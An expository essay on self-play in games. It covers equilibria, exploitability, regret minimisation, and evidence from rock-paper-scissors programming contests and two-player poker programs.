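# Whether unexploitability is the right goal for self-play agents

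## Self-play, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

Self-play trains an agent by having it play a game against current or earlier copies of itself. The agent needs no human teacher, since every improvement in its play also gives it a stronger opponent to learn from. Arthur Samuel used the method for a checkers program in the 1950s. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) traces its history from Samuel's program through TD-Gammon, which taught itself backgammon to master level, to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go with very little built-in knowledge of the games. Later work extended self-play to games with hidden information. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a recent example, Ataraxos, which plays far above human level at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces.

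One way to judge a self-play agent is to have it play against humans or other programs. Researchers who study two-player games with opposed interests often prefer a stricter test, the agent's exploitability. This is how much an opponent could win if they knew the agent's policy perfectly and played the best possible reply. Whether an agent should aim for low exploitability depends on the game and on the opponents it will face.

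### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy is three probabilities. In poker, it has to cover every combination of the player's cards and the betting so far.

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel out, and the players' interests may partly coincide. Two drivers meeting at a junction are in a general-sum game because a collision hurts both.

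A best response is a policy that earns the most against fixed policies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each sign with probability one third. Every reply to that policy earns zero on average, so neither player gains by switching. Any other policy loses on average to some reply.

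A Nash equilibrium is stable, but not necessarily good for the players. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, give the Stag Hunt as an example. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both hunting rabbits is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would catch nothing, but each gets only a fraction of what they would get by hunting the stag together.

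### What the minimax theorem guarantees

An equilibrium policy is much more valuable in two-player zero-sum games than in other games, because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. According to the survey chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the theorem attracted little notice until he and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944.

In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) describe a betting game in which a Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right, and a Chooser picks a hand and keeps what she finds. If she always picks the same hand, a Hider who knows this will leave it empty. If she instead picks the left hand with probability 2/3, she expects 2/3 of a coin whatever he does: 2/3 × 1 if he has used his left hand, or 1/3 × 2 if he has used his right. The Hider can limit her expected winnings to 2/3 of a coin by using his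 left hand with probability 2/3. The game is therefore worth 2/3 of a coin to her, and neither player needs to keep their probabilities secret.

Write $x$ for a policy of player 1, $y$ for a policy of player 2, and $u(x,y)$ for player 1's expected payoff, so that player 2 receives $-u(x,y)$. By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number $V$, the value of the game, such that

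$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 then picks the reply that harms player 1 most, while on the right player 2 commits first. The two sides are equal only because policies may randomise. Without randomisation, the Chooser can't guarantee herself any coins, and the Hider can't guarantee losing less than one coin.

An equilibrium policy secures the value of the game against any opponent. Let $(a,b)$ be an equilibrium, and let $V$ be the most that any policy can guarantee player 1. Since $b$ is a best response to $a$, no opponent can push player 1 below $u(a,b)$ while she plays $a$. So $a$ guarantees her $u(a,b)$, which means $u(a,b) \le V$. Since $a$ is a best response to $b$, no policy earns player 1 more than $u(a,b)$ against $b$, so $V \le u(a,b)$. Hence $u(a,b)=V$, so $a$ earns at least $V$ against every opponent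 and $b$ concedes at most $V$.

Equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game are also interchangeable. Suppose $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ are both equilibria of a game with value $V$. If player 1 plays $a$ and player 2 plays $d$, player 1 gets exactly $V$, because $a$ guarantees at least $V$ and $d$ limits player 1 to at most $V$. Neither player can do better by switching, so $(a,d)$ is also an equilibrium. The players can therefore choose their strategies from different equilibria without agreeing on one beforehand.

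In general, players who choose their strategies from different equilibria may not end up in an equilibrium. *Strictly Competitive Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, uses the example of the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. It is an equilibrium for both to go to the football or for both to go to the ballet. If one follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they spend the evening apart.

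Interchangeability makes it reasonable to train an agent only against copies of itself and then have it play unfamiliar opponents, because its strategy is safe whichever equilibrium the copies have found. These guarantees don't hold for equilibria in games with more than two players or in general-sum games.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is its shortfall from the value of the game when the opponent plays a best response:

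$$\text{expl}(x) = V - \min_y u(x,y).$$

It is zero exactly when the policy secures $V$. For a pair of policies, researchers commonly average the two players' shortfalls. The value then drops out, which is convenient, since in a large game nobody may know it:

$$\text{expl}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{x'} u(x',y) - \min_{y'} u(x,y')\Big].$$

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) leaves out the factor of one half, so exploitability figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same play.

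Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each, and the loser of each round gives the winner one point. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even on average, because his wins over scissors balance his losses to paper. If he always plays scissors, he loses an average of 0.25 points a round. If he always plays paper, he wins an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, because he beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. No mixture of the three signs can do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is a best response. The game's value is zero by symmetry, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. The equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0, and always playing rock has the maximum, 1.

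Exploitability can be a very coarse measure of skill. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong chess program with one losing line that a clever opponent could find is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, though most people would call the first a far better chess player.

### Two objectives

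An agent's designer has a choice of what to maximise. The worst-case objective is the minimum payoff over all opponents:

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y).$$

The average-case objective is the expected payoff over a stated distribution $D$ of opponents:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\,[u(x,y)].$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy that maximizes the worst-case payoff is an equilibrium policy. Finding one requires knowing the rules and payoffs but nothing about the opponent. Choosing it in effect assumes that the opponent may find the best response. *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes beliefs that would make this the right choice. If player 1 is sure that her opponent knows how their two policies fare against each other, and that he would switch to any policy that served him better, she can't expect more than $V$, because he could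 always switch to his own equilibrium policy. Her equilibrium policy gives her at least $V$, so she can't expect to do better with any other policy. The argument no longer holds if she has reason to think that he is ignorant or careless.

The average-case objective needs $D$, which has to come from records of past play or from an opponent model (an estimate of how a particular player or population behaves), and has to stay roughly right after the agent is in use. Suppose a population of rock-paper-scissors players shows scissors half the time and each of the other signs a quarter of the time. Against them, an agent that always shows rock wins an average of 0.25 points a round, while the equilibrium policy averages zero. If the players notice and switch to paper, the agent that always shows rock loses one point every round.

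Rudolph and colleagues justify the worst-case objective largely on the grounds that the distribution $D$ may be impractical to find or may not exist. This is a good reason for a researcher building a general game-player, but a weaker one for somebody who has a million recorded games by the people the agent will face.

How much an agent gives up by ignoring its opponent varies a lot from game to game. Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium policy against a badly trained agent in two small games. The policy won 30% of what a best response could have won in Leduc poker, a simplified version of poker, and 87% in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game.

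Some algorithms aim to perform well in both the worst case and the average case. DiGiovanni and Zell list a worst-case criterion, "safety", and an average-case one, "targeted optimality", which requires a near-best response to any opponent from a specified class. The AWESOME algorithm first assumes that its opponents follow fixed policies and exploits them. If the evidence goes against that assumption, it switches to an equilibrium that it computed beforehand. It provably converges to a best response against fixed opponents and to an equilibrium against copies of itself, but no comparably strong bound limits its losses before it converges.

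### Why self-play approaches equilibrium

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version against the latest one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this works when strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. A version that plays rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but all of them are maximally exploitable.

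Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, fixes this by making each new policy a best response to the average of all the opponent's earlier policies. Starting from rock, both players move to paper and stay there for a while, since rock still counts in the average. Once paper outnumbers rock by more than two to one, scissors becomes the better reply. The players keep cycling, but their running averages move towards one third for each sign. If the averages converge, they must converge to an equilibrium, because each player keeps choosing best responses to the other's average. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the averages goes to zero. Endriss (2024) states in the lecture slides *Zero-Sum Games* that this convergence does not hold for games in general.

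Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, rests on a different idea, and here a few lines show why it is the average that converges. A player's regret is how much more per round the best single policy would have earned, in hindsight, against the opponent's actual sequence of play. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the players' average policies after many rounds, and $\bar{u}$ the average payoff that player 1 actually received. The two regrets are

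$$R_1 = \max_x u(x,\bar{y}) - \bar{u}, \qquad R_2 = \bar{u} - \min_y u(\bar{x},y).$$

Add them, and $\bar{u}$ cancels, because what one player received the other paid:

$$R_1 + R_2 = \max_x u(x,\bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x},y) = 2\,\text{expl}(\bar{x},\bar{y}).$$

If both players' regret goes to zero as they learn, the exploitability of their average policies also goes to zero. This result doesn't limit the exploitability of the policy either player uses in the latest round.

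CFR makes this practical in games with many moves. It keeps a separate tally of regrets at each information state, the situation as one player sees it, without the opponent's hidden cards. In the next round, it chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. Schmid and colleagues state that the error of the average policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds.

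Convergence is often faster in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a test on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. CFR brought exploitability below 0.01 within 930 iterations, and CFR+, a later variant, did so within 340. A version of fictitious play stuck at 0.33. This does not contradict the convergence result, because the implementation did not compute true best responses. It treated all of the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, whatever the betting had revealed.

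The cancellation above also assumes that the players update together, but in CFR+ they update in turn. Burch and colleagues reproduce a counterexample in which players who update in turn both have zero regret while their exploitability never falls. They then repair the proof for CFR+ by showing that its updates never make a policy worse against the opponent's current policy.

### Why training in large games stops short

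These guarantees hold for algorithms that visit every situation and compute exactly. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points. A program for a game of that size relies on a neural network to generalise from the situations it has sampled to those it has not, and each part of the idealised method gets harder. Each step of fictitious play requires a best response, and finding one means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. CFR adapted to sampled games produces very noisy estimates of regret, and neural networks learn badly from those. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, but the network holds only the latest one, so the average has to be stored or approximated separately.

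Rudolph and colleagues wrote code to compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of information states each, and compared seven learning algorithms across 7,000 training runs. The deep-learning descendants of fictitious play and CFR did no better than generic policy gradient methods, which make actions that have paid off more likely while keeping the policy somewhat random and each change small. This result casts doubt on the view that a theoretical guarantee for the idealised algorithm carries over to its neural version. The researchers caution that four of the five games resemble one another and that they tested only one member of each family. Preliminary experiments also suggested that exploitability was still falling for all the algorithms when the runs ended, at 10 million steps. Training of this kind stops when the budget runs out, and the resulting policy has some unknown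 amount of exploitability.

### What a trained exploiter can show

An agent's exploitability is usually unknown because measuring it exactly requires searching the whole game. This was barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, and is not feasible for no-limit hold'em or Go. The usual substitute is to train an exploiter, an agent whose only task is to beat one fixed agent. Because that agent doesn't change, the exploiter faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

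An exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. No opponent can win more than a best response does, so if an exploiter wins half a point a game, the true figure is at least half a point and may be far higher. Timbers and colleagues measured this gap in a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, using crude players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player who always calls, their learned exploiter won 1.61 big blinds a game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) out of a possible 2.33, or 69%. An older hand-designed test called local best response won nearly the full amount. Against a player who acts at random, the learned exploiter won 98.9% of the maximum and local best response won 64.6%. Either method, used alone, would have considerably underestimated the exploitability of one of these very bad players.

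An exploiter's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. A win proves that the agent has a weakness, as exploiters have shown against strong Go programs, but an exploiter that fails may only have been too weak, or unlucky early on. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter learned to beat a program taken from an early point in its training but not later versions of it. They attribute this to the exploiter never winning a game against the later versions, which left it with nothing to learn from.

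## Rock-paper-scissors tournaments: why the equilibrium player does not win

No opponent can win on average against a rock-paper-scissors player who shows each sign with equal probability. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, say that someone who played this way in a tournament would not win. The uniform policy averages zero against a champion, but it also averages zero against an entrant who always shows rock, whom the other competitors will beat in nearly every round.

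Shoham and colleagues draw their evidence from human rock-paper-scissors championships, whose winners, they say, are never equilibrium players. In October 2005, 495 people entered one in Toronto. The winner, a lawyer named Andrew Bergel, said he read his opponents' minds and did not plan his throws in advance.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the matches were very short. In a knockout with 495 entrants, the winner needs about nine victories in a row. A uniform player has an even chance in each match, so its chance of winning the event is 1 in 512, about the same as the average entrant's. Even a player who wins 60% of their matches would win the event only 1% of the time.

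Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, raise a different objection, that there is no reason to expect the winner of a tournament to be playing an equilibrium strategy, even if the entrants as a whole are in equilibrium. If a third of the entrants always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors, some will do well because of whom they happen to meet, but none could have expected to gain by switching. To show that a population is out of equilibrium, one has to find a strategy that does better in expectation against the whole population.

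### Repeated play

Shoham and colleagues argue that in repeated games in general, an equilibrium is a poor guide both to what real opponents will do and to how to play against them. A policy for repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, has to cover every possible history of play, and ten rounds can unfold in about 3.5 billion ways. No player can think through all such policies, so real opponents have habits.

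They think, however, that equilibria become more instructive as the game gets simpler and is repeated for longer. They believe that two players who played rock-paper-scissors for long enough would tend towards the equilibrium, especially if both were computer programs, which can randomise easily. They also accept that approximate equilibria had helped programmers write effective poker players.

In a repeated general-sum game, playing the equilibrium of a single round can earn a player less than another strategy would. Shoham and colleagues describe a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down always earns the first player one point more than Up. But if she keeps playing Down, the second player's best response is Left, and she gets 2 points a round. If she keeps playing Up, his best response is Right, and she gets 3. Playing Up teaches him to play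 Right, which is better for both of them. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, adds that this works only on an opponent who learns, and that two players who both try to teach can do badly.

### Five research agendas

Shoham and colleagues think that researchers often leave it unclear what their learning algorithms are for, and they list five possible purposes:

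- Computational: to calculate some property of a game, such as an equilibrium.
- Descriptive: to model how people, animals or organisations learn.
- Normative: to find out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another.
- Prescriptive and cooperative: to control a team of agents that share a payoff.
- Prescriptive and non-cooperative: to earn a high reward for one agent among agents that somebody else controls.

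Much computational work aims to find equilibria, and normative work studies them. Prescriptive work is about how to design either a team of agents or a single agent, and equilibrium is not a goal in either case. Members of a team can't deviate from the program their designer gives them, so Shoham and colleagues see little role for equilibrium analysis there. For a single agent among strangers, they write that convergence to an equilibrium "is not a goal in and of itself". A designer who wants an equilibrium policy therefore has to justify it by the reward it will bring. In a two-player zero-sum game, the justification would be the guaranteed value, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

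The replies mostly accept this. The economists Fudenberg and Levine care most about the descriptive purpose and want to know when people's play will come to look like an equilibrium, but they agree that convergence to equilibrium should not be the main reason to be interested in a learning rule. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, give equilibria more credit because, in models where successful strategies spread through a population, any state that the population returns to after a small disturbance is a Nash equilibrium. This supports using equilibria to predict where a population will settle, but it doesn't establish how one agent should play against a population that has not settled.

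Stone's main complaint is that the five agendas are still too close to game theory. In simulated robot soccer, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. He saw little hope of finding any kind of equilibrium for such a game with the methods of the time. If so, a designer can't aim for an equilibrium policy, whatever its merits.

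### What it costs to exploit an opponent

Always showing paper earns 0.25 points a round against the player who shows rock half the time, while the uniform policy earns nothing. An agent that moves a share $s$ of its play from the uniform policy to paper gains $0.25s$ a round if the player keeps to this habit. But the agent then shows paper more often than rock, by a margin of $s$, so an opponent who knew this could win $s$ a round by always showing scissors.

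Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent is the one the agent has modelled, and suppose that he is otherwise a perfect exploiter. The expected gain from the shift is

$$0.25\,s\,p \;-\; s\,(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8. The size of the shift makes no difference to this threshold, so a small shift requires as much confidence in the model as a large one. More generally, if always showing paper earns $e$ points a round against the modelled opponent, the threshold is $1/(1+e)$. It is 0.5 for an opponent who always shows rock, and over 0.95 for one whose habit is worth only 0.05 points a round.

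The agent can do better by playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. This mixture earns 1/6 of a point a round from the modelled opponent and risks losing 1/3, so its expected score is positive when $p$ is above 2/3. Always playing paper is best only when $p$ is above 8/9.

### The programming competitions

Long matches between programs are a much better test than human championships. Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, organised two such competitions, which ICGA's *Roshambo* page dates to September 1999 and July 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. The programs were not told their opponents' identities and could use only the moves made so far in the match.

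In the newsgroup thread *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) told entrants that they could not submit the uniform random player and should not want to, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". He distinguished optimal play, which cannot lose on average, from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses but has to take a risk to do so. He had also announced that the field would include some weak programs, so a program that drew every match could not win.

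Even the uniform player's guarantee holds only if its moves are unpredictable. Tim Dierks, an entrant, wrote a program that reverse-engineered the random number generator and won every round against the random player. Billings congratulated him but kept the program out of the official event.

Another participant, Randolph Jones, argued in the thread that any program that isn't random must be predictable to some other program, so the result would depend on which programs entered. Billings replied that the strongest programs were objectively stronger and that the exact mix of entrants would matter little.

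Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won the first competition and came third in the second. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program runs several predictors at once. Some count how often the opponent has shown each sign, and others look for earlier stretches of play that match the latest moves. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019) explains how the program also second-guesses the opponent. If a predictor predicts rock, the simple reply is paper. An opponent who foresees paper will show scissors, so the reply to that opponent is rock, and one more step leads to scissors. Iocaine Powder tracks how well each of these replies would have done so far and plays the most successful. One of its predictors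 picks at random, which gives the program something close to the equilibrium policy to fall back on when the others are losing. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, which won the second competition, added better history matching to this design.

RPSContest, a later online competition, ranked programs by the share of matches they won instead of by margin of victory, and the random player still placed near the middle. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the top programs win 80% to 90% of their matches and random play wins about 50%.

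### Scoring programs on both measures

Lanctot and colleagues turned 43 programs from Billings's competitions into a benchmark. Competitors wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are the simple programs with which Billings had filled out the field. The benchmark gives each program two scores. The population return is its average winnings over a 1,000-round match against a program drawn at random from the 43. The within-population exploitability is the most that any of the 43 wins from it on average. These are some of the results:

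| Program | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 |
| Phasenbott | 232.2 | 111.7 |
| Halbot | 212.4 | 176.2 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 |
| MarkovBails | 111.2 | 17.6 |
| Uniform random | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 |

The rankings of the 43 programs by return and by exploitability partly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Greenberg and Iocaine Powder are near the top of both lists, and programs that follow a rigid rule are at the bottom of both. But the uniform random player is the least exploitable program and only 27th on return, while RussRocker4 is 8th on return and 35th on exploitability. A designer who looked at exploitability alone would choose the random player over Greenberg, even though it does only about two points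 a match better against the worst opponent and 288 points worse against the average one.

These results also pass Fudenberg and Levine's test. Greenberg's return shows that some strategy has an expected score far above zero against the whole population, so the population was nowhere near equilibrium, partly because Billings had put weak programs into it. Play between the two best programs did look like what Shoham and colleagues expected of long matches. Neither can have beaten the other by more than about five points in 1,000 rounds, since no program beat either of them by more than that.

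An experiment by Lanctot and colleagues bears on Jones's worry about luck. They trained an agent against 33 of the programs and tested it on the other 10. It won 120 to 130 points a match against programs it had not trained against, compared with about 220 when it trained and played against all 43. The programs evidently share habits, and some of the skill of exploiting them carries over to new opponents, but much of it does not.

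The exploitability scores are lower bounds, sometimes very loose ones. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each program and took the best result, which averaged 420 points a match, compared with 316 for the strongest opponent within the population. They also tested Chinchilla, a language model, by asking it to predict the opponent's next move and then playing whatever beat the prediction. The largest version had a return of 201 and a within-population exploitability of only 46. But this method uses no randomness, so an opponent with a copy of the model could work out every move in advance and win all 1,000 rounds.

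Agents that had trained only against a copy of themselves had low returns, and the best of them won 18 points a match from the population. Regularized Nash Dynamics, an algorithm designed to converge to equilibrium, was hard to exploit but had a return close to zero. The best learning agent, PopRL, played some of its training matches against a copy of itself and the rest against the 43 programs, and reached a return of 258 with an exploitability of 11. Unlike the competitors of 1999 and 2000, it had trained against the programs it would face.

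For an overall ranking, Lanctot and colleagues subtract exploitability from return. This in effect assumes that half of a program's matches are against a random member of the population and half are against the opponent that does best against it. They acknowledge that other uses may call for other weights. Greenberg comes first on this measure with 284.5, followed by Iocaine Powder with 250.0, and PopRL would be third with 247.0.

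### A compromise standard

Greenberg could do well on both measures because it learned about its opponent during the match. In 2005, Powers and Shoham proposed a formal standard for such agents, which Shoham and colleagues summarise. It combines targeted optimality and safety, the two criteria that DiGiovanni and Zell list, and allows a small shortfall $\epsilon$ on each. The agent must earn nearly the best possible payoff against a class of opponents chosen by the designer, and nearly its guaranteed payoff against anyone else. It must also do well against copies of itself. This last requirement makes no difference in rock-paper-scissors, where two copies of any program average zero against each other, but it matters in games where the players can gain by cooperating.

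Over a long match, an agent can exploit an opponent with much less risk than the calculation above suggested. Suppose an agent shows paper every round until it is 20 points behind, and then switches to the uniform policy for the rest of the 1,000 rounds. No opponent can expect to win more than 20 points from it, or 0.02 a round. Against the player who shows rock half the time, it wins about 250 points on average, and the chance that it ever falls 20 points behind is about one in a million. Playing this way raises the agent's expected score if its model of the opponent has even an 8% chance of being right. Researchers have developed more refined ways to limit this risk for two-player poker.

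Powers and Shoham proved that their algorithm meets all three requirements in repeated two-player games, including general-sum ones, when the target class is opponents who use the same probabilities every round. Few of Billings's entrants would have belonged to that class, because nearly all of them reacted to the history of play. Later work by the same group extended the result to opponents who react to recent moves. Against an opponent outside the target class, the standard requires only the safe payoff, so any guarantee beyond that depends on how well the designer has predicted the agent's opponents.

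## Two-player poker: safe play and the profit from weak opponents

In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect to win money from most opponents, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium policy only breaks even on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built some of the strongest poker programs, note that every superhuman program in checkers, chess, Go or two-player poker reached that level by trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than by looking for its opponent's weaknesses.

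Unlike an opponent of the uniform rock-paper-scissors policy, a poker player can make many mistakes. A player who calls a bet with a hand that cannot win loses chips, and an equilibrium policy wins them without detecting the error or changing its play. One seat is usually better than the other, but the players alternate seats, so an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average over a match.

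Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, comes very close to this ideal. It plays limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. Lisý and Bowling (2016) report in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that its strategy took over 900 years of processor time to compute and fills 11 terabytes. An opponent who knew that strategy perfectly could win just under one thousandth of a big blind (1 mbb) per hand from it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) estimate in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that a player with an edge of 10 mbb per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. The number of hands needed grows with the inverse square of the edge, so an opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy would need more than 100 million hands for the same certainty.

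A much rougher approximation can also do well. Johanson and colleagues tested CFR5, an early limit hold'em program that CFR had produced from a simplified version of the game, against seven other programs. CFR5 beat all of them, by 17 to 123 mbb a hand, but it won only 93 mbb a hand from the worst of them, A60. A counter-strategy designed for A60 won 2,170. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, the average of the two forced bets.

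### Which mistakes an equilibrium policy punishes

Kuhn poker is small enough to show why the profit can be so low. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet one more chip or pass. The second player can call or fold after a bet, and can pass or bet after a pass. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

In equilibrium, the first player bets with a jack with some probability $c$, never bets with a queen, and bets with a king with probability $3c$. If she bets and her opponent has the queen, the chance that she has the king is 3/4. Calling means paying one chip for a 1/4 chance of winning three, so against her equilibrium policy he does equally well on average whether he always calls with the queen or always folds it. Calling with a jack, however, always loses a chip.

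Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated what an equilibrium policy wins from several simple players, averaged over the two seats. A player who always passes and folds loses 0.14 chips a hand to it, but would lose a whole chip to a best response. Two others lose nothing to it: the "nit", who bets and calls only with a king, and the "maniac", who bets with a jack or a king and calls with a queen or a king. A best response would win 0.25 chips a hand from either of them, but winning anything from them requires departing from equilibrium. An equilibrium policy profits only from actions that do worse than others against that policy. Brown and Sandholm's claim that it will win if the opponent ever chooses a suboptimal action is true only of those actions.

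### Equilibria that earn different amounts

Kuhn poker has an equilibrium for every value of $c$ from 0 to 1/3. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) compares nine of them. In the first seat against a best response, all nine lost 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game. Their earnings differed against fixed weak opponents. For example, policies that bluffed more often with a jack won more from a player who folds too much.

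Against two of Murgoci and colleagues' players, the first player's profit depends on which equilibrium strategy she chooses. One of them always passes and folds. Against him she earns $2c/3$ chips a hand, which is nothing if she never bluffs and 0.22 chips if she bluffs as often as equilibrium allows. The other always bets and calls with a queen, never bets with a king, and calls with a king only 60% of the time. Against him she earns $(0.5 - 0.4c)/3$, which falls from 0.17 chips to 0.12 as $c$ rises. Bluffing more raises her profit against the first opponent but lowers it against the second, so no equilibrium is best against both.

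Even a designer who refuses to take any risk must therefore choose among strategies with zero exploitability. A designer who expects timid opponents could pick the equilibrium with the most bluffing and keep the full guarantee.

If the designer doesn't choose an equilibrium, the training algorithm determines which one the agent learns. Leal studied regularised self-play, which keeps the policy close to a slowly changing reference policy. When the reference began as uniform random play, training settled at about $c = 0.18$ in all 20 runs. When it began at a particular equilibrium, training ended close to that equilibrium, with an average error of 0.007 across five games. The games were small enough for Leal to calculate every payoff exactly, and in one of them the method missed the target equilibrium when it was near the end of the range. Nobody has shown that the method works in a game the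 size of hold'em.

### How exploitable the no-limit programs were

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the game is far too large to solve the way Cepheus solved limit hold'em. Before 2017, the best programs instead solved a smaller, abstract game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match, the program looked up the nearest situation in the abstract game and played what it had computed there. The resulting strategy is close to an equilibrium of the abstract game, but it may be far from an equilibrium of real poker.

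Until Lisý and Bowling devised local best response, researchers judged these programs mainly by matches against one another. Their test plays ordinary hands against a program and has access to its policy. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using how often the policy takes that action with each hand. It then estimates the value of each possible bet by assuming that the program will either fold at once or call, with no further betting after a call.

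Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $k$ the cost of calling, and $a$ the size of a raise. If the program folds with probability $f$, and the tester has probability $w$ of beating the hands that don't fold, the estimated value of the raise is

$$f\,P + (1-f)\,\big[\,w\,(P+a) - (1-w)\,(k+a)\,\big].$$

The tester picks the action with the highest estimate, or folds if none is above zero. It looks only one action ahead, so it can miss better plans. Its winnings, like any exploiter's, are only a lower bound on exploitability.

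Lisý and Bowling ran the test on four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including those that came second and third in 2016. The table gives the tester's best result against each:

| Program | Loss to local best response (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand, against any opponent | 750 |

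All four lost at least four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Yet no match between the top three programs of 2016 had a margin above 24 mbb a hand. The programs were well matched because they had similar designs and none could find the others' large weaknesses. Slumbot also beat Act1, although the tester won more from Slumbot. The tester's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, so they can't prove that Slumbot was the more exploitable of the two, but winning a match is no reason to think the winner is closer to equilibrium.

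Most of the losses came from grouping hands together. The tester won between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb a hand when it used only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. The programs' abstract games included nearly all of these actions, so the programs had prepared for the bets and still misplayed their cards. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only these few bets. When the tester kept to the same bets, it lost 536 mbb a hand, although an exact best response would have won 90. When it used other bet sizes, it won 2,403. The tester's initial failure made the program look safe, even though it had a huge weakness just outside the first set of bets.

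The test used information that no competitor had: how a program would play each of 1,326 possible hands. An opponent who sees only the cards turned over at the end of a hand would need a very long time to learn as much. The programs' win rates were therefore a fair guide to how they would do against similar programs that had little information about them, but not against an opponent that had obtained a copy.

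### Libratus and Stratego

Lisý and Bowling concluded that a close approximation to equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would need a substantially different approach. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes one. The program first computes a rough policy for the whole game. During play, it computes a finer policy for the part of the game it has reached, repeating this as the hand goes on. If the opponent makes a bet that isn't in the abstract game, the program can work out a reply to that exact bet instead of rounding it to one that is.

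A player can't solve part of a poker game (a subgame) in isolation. The best way to play a strong hand now depends on how the player would have played weak hands, and on what the opponent could have gained by choosing differently earlier. The new policy for the subgame must not give the opponent a reason to change their earlier play. Brown and Sandholm use methods that account for this, and they report far lower exploitability when the program solves subgames repeatedly.

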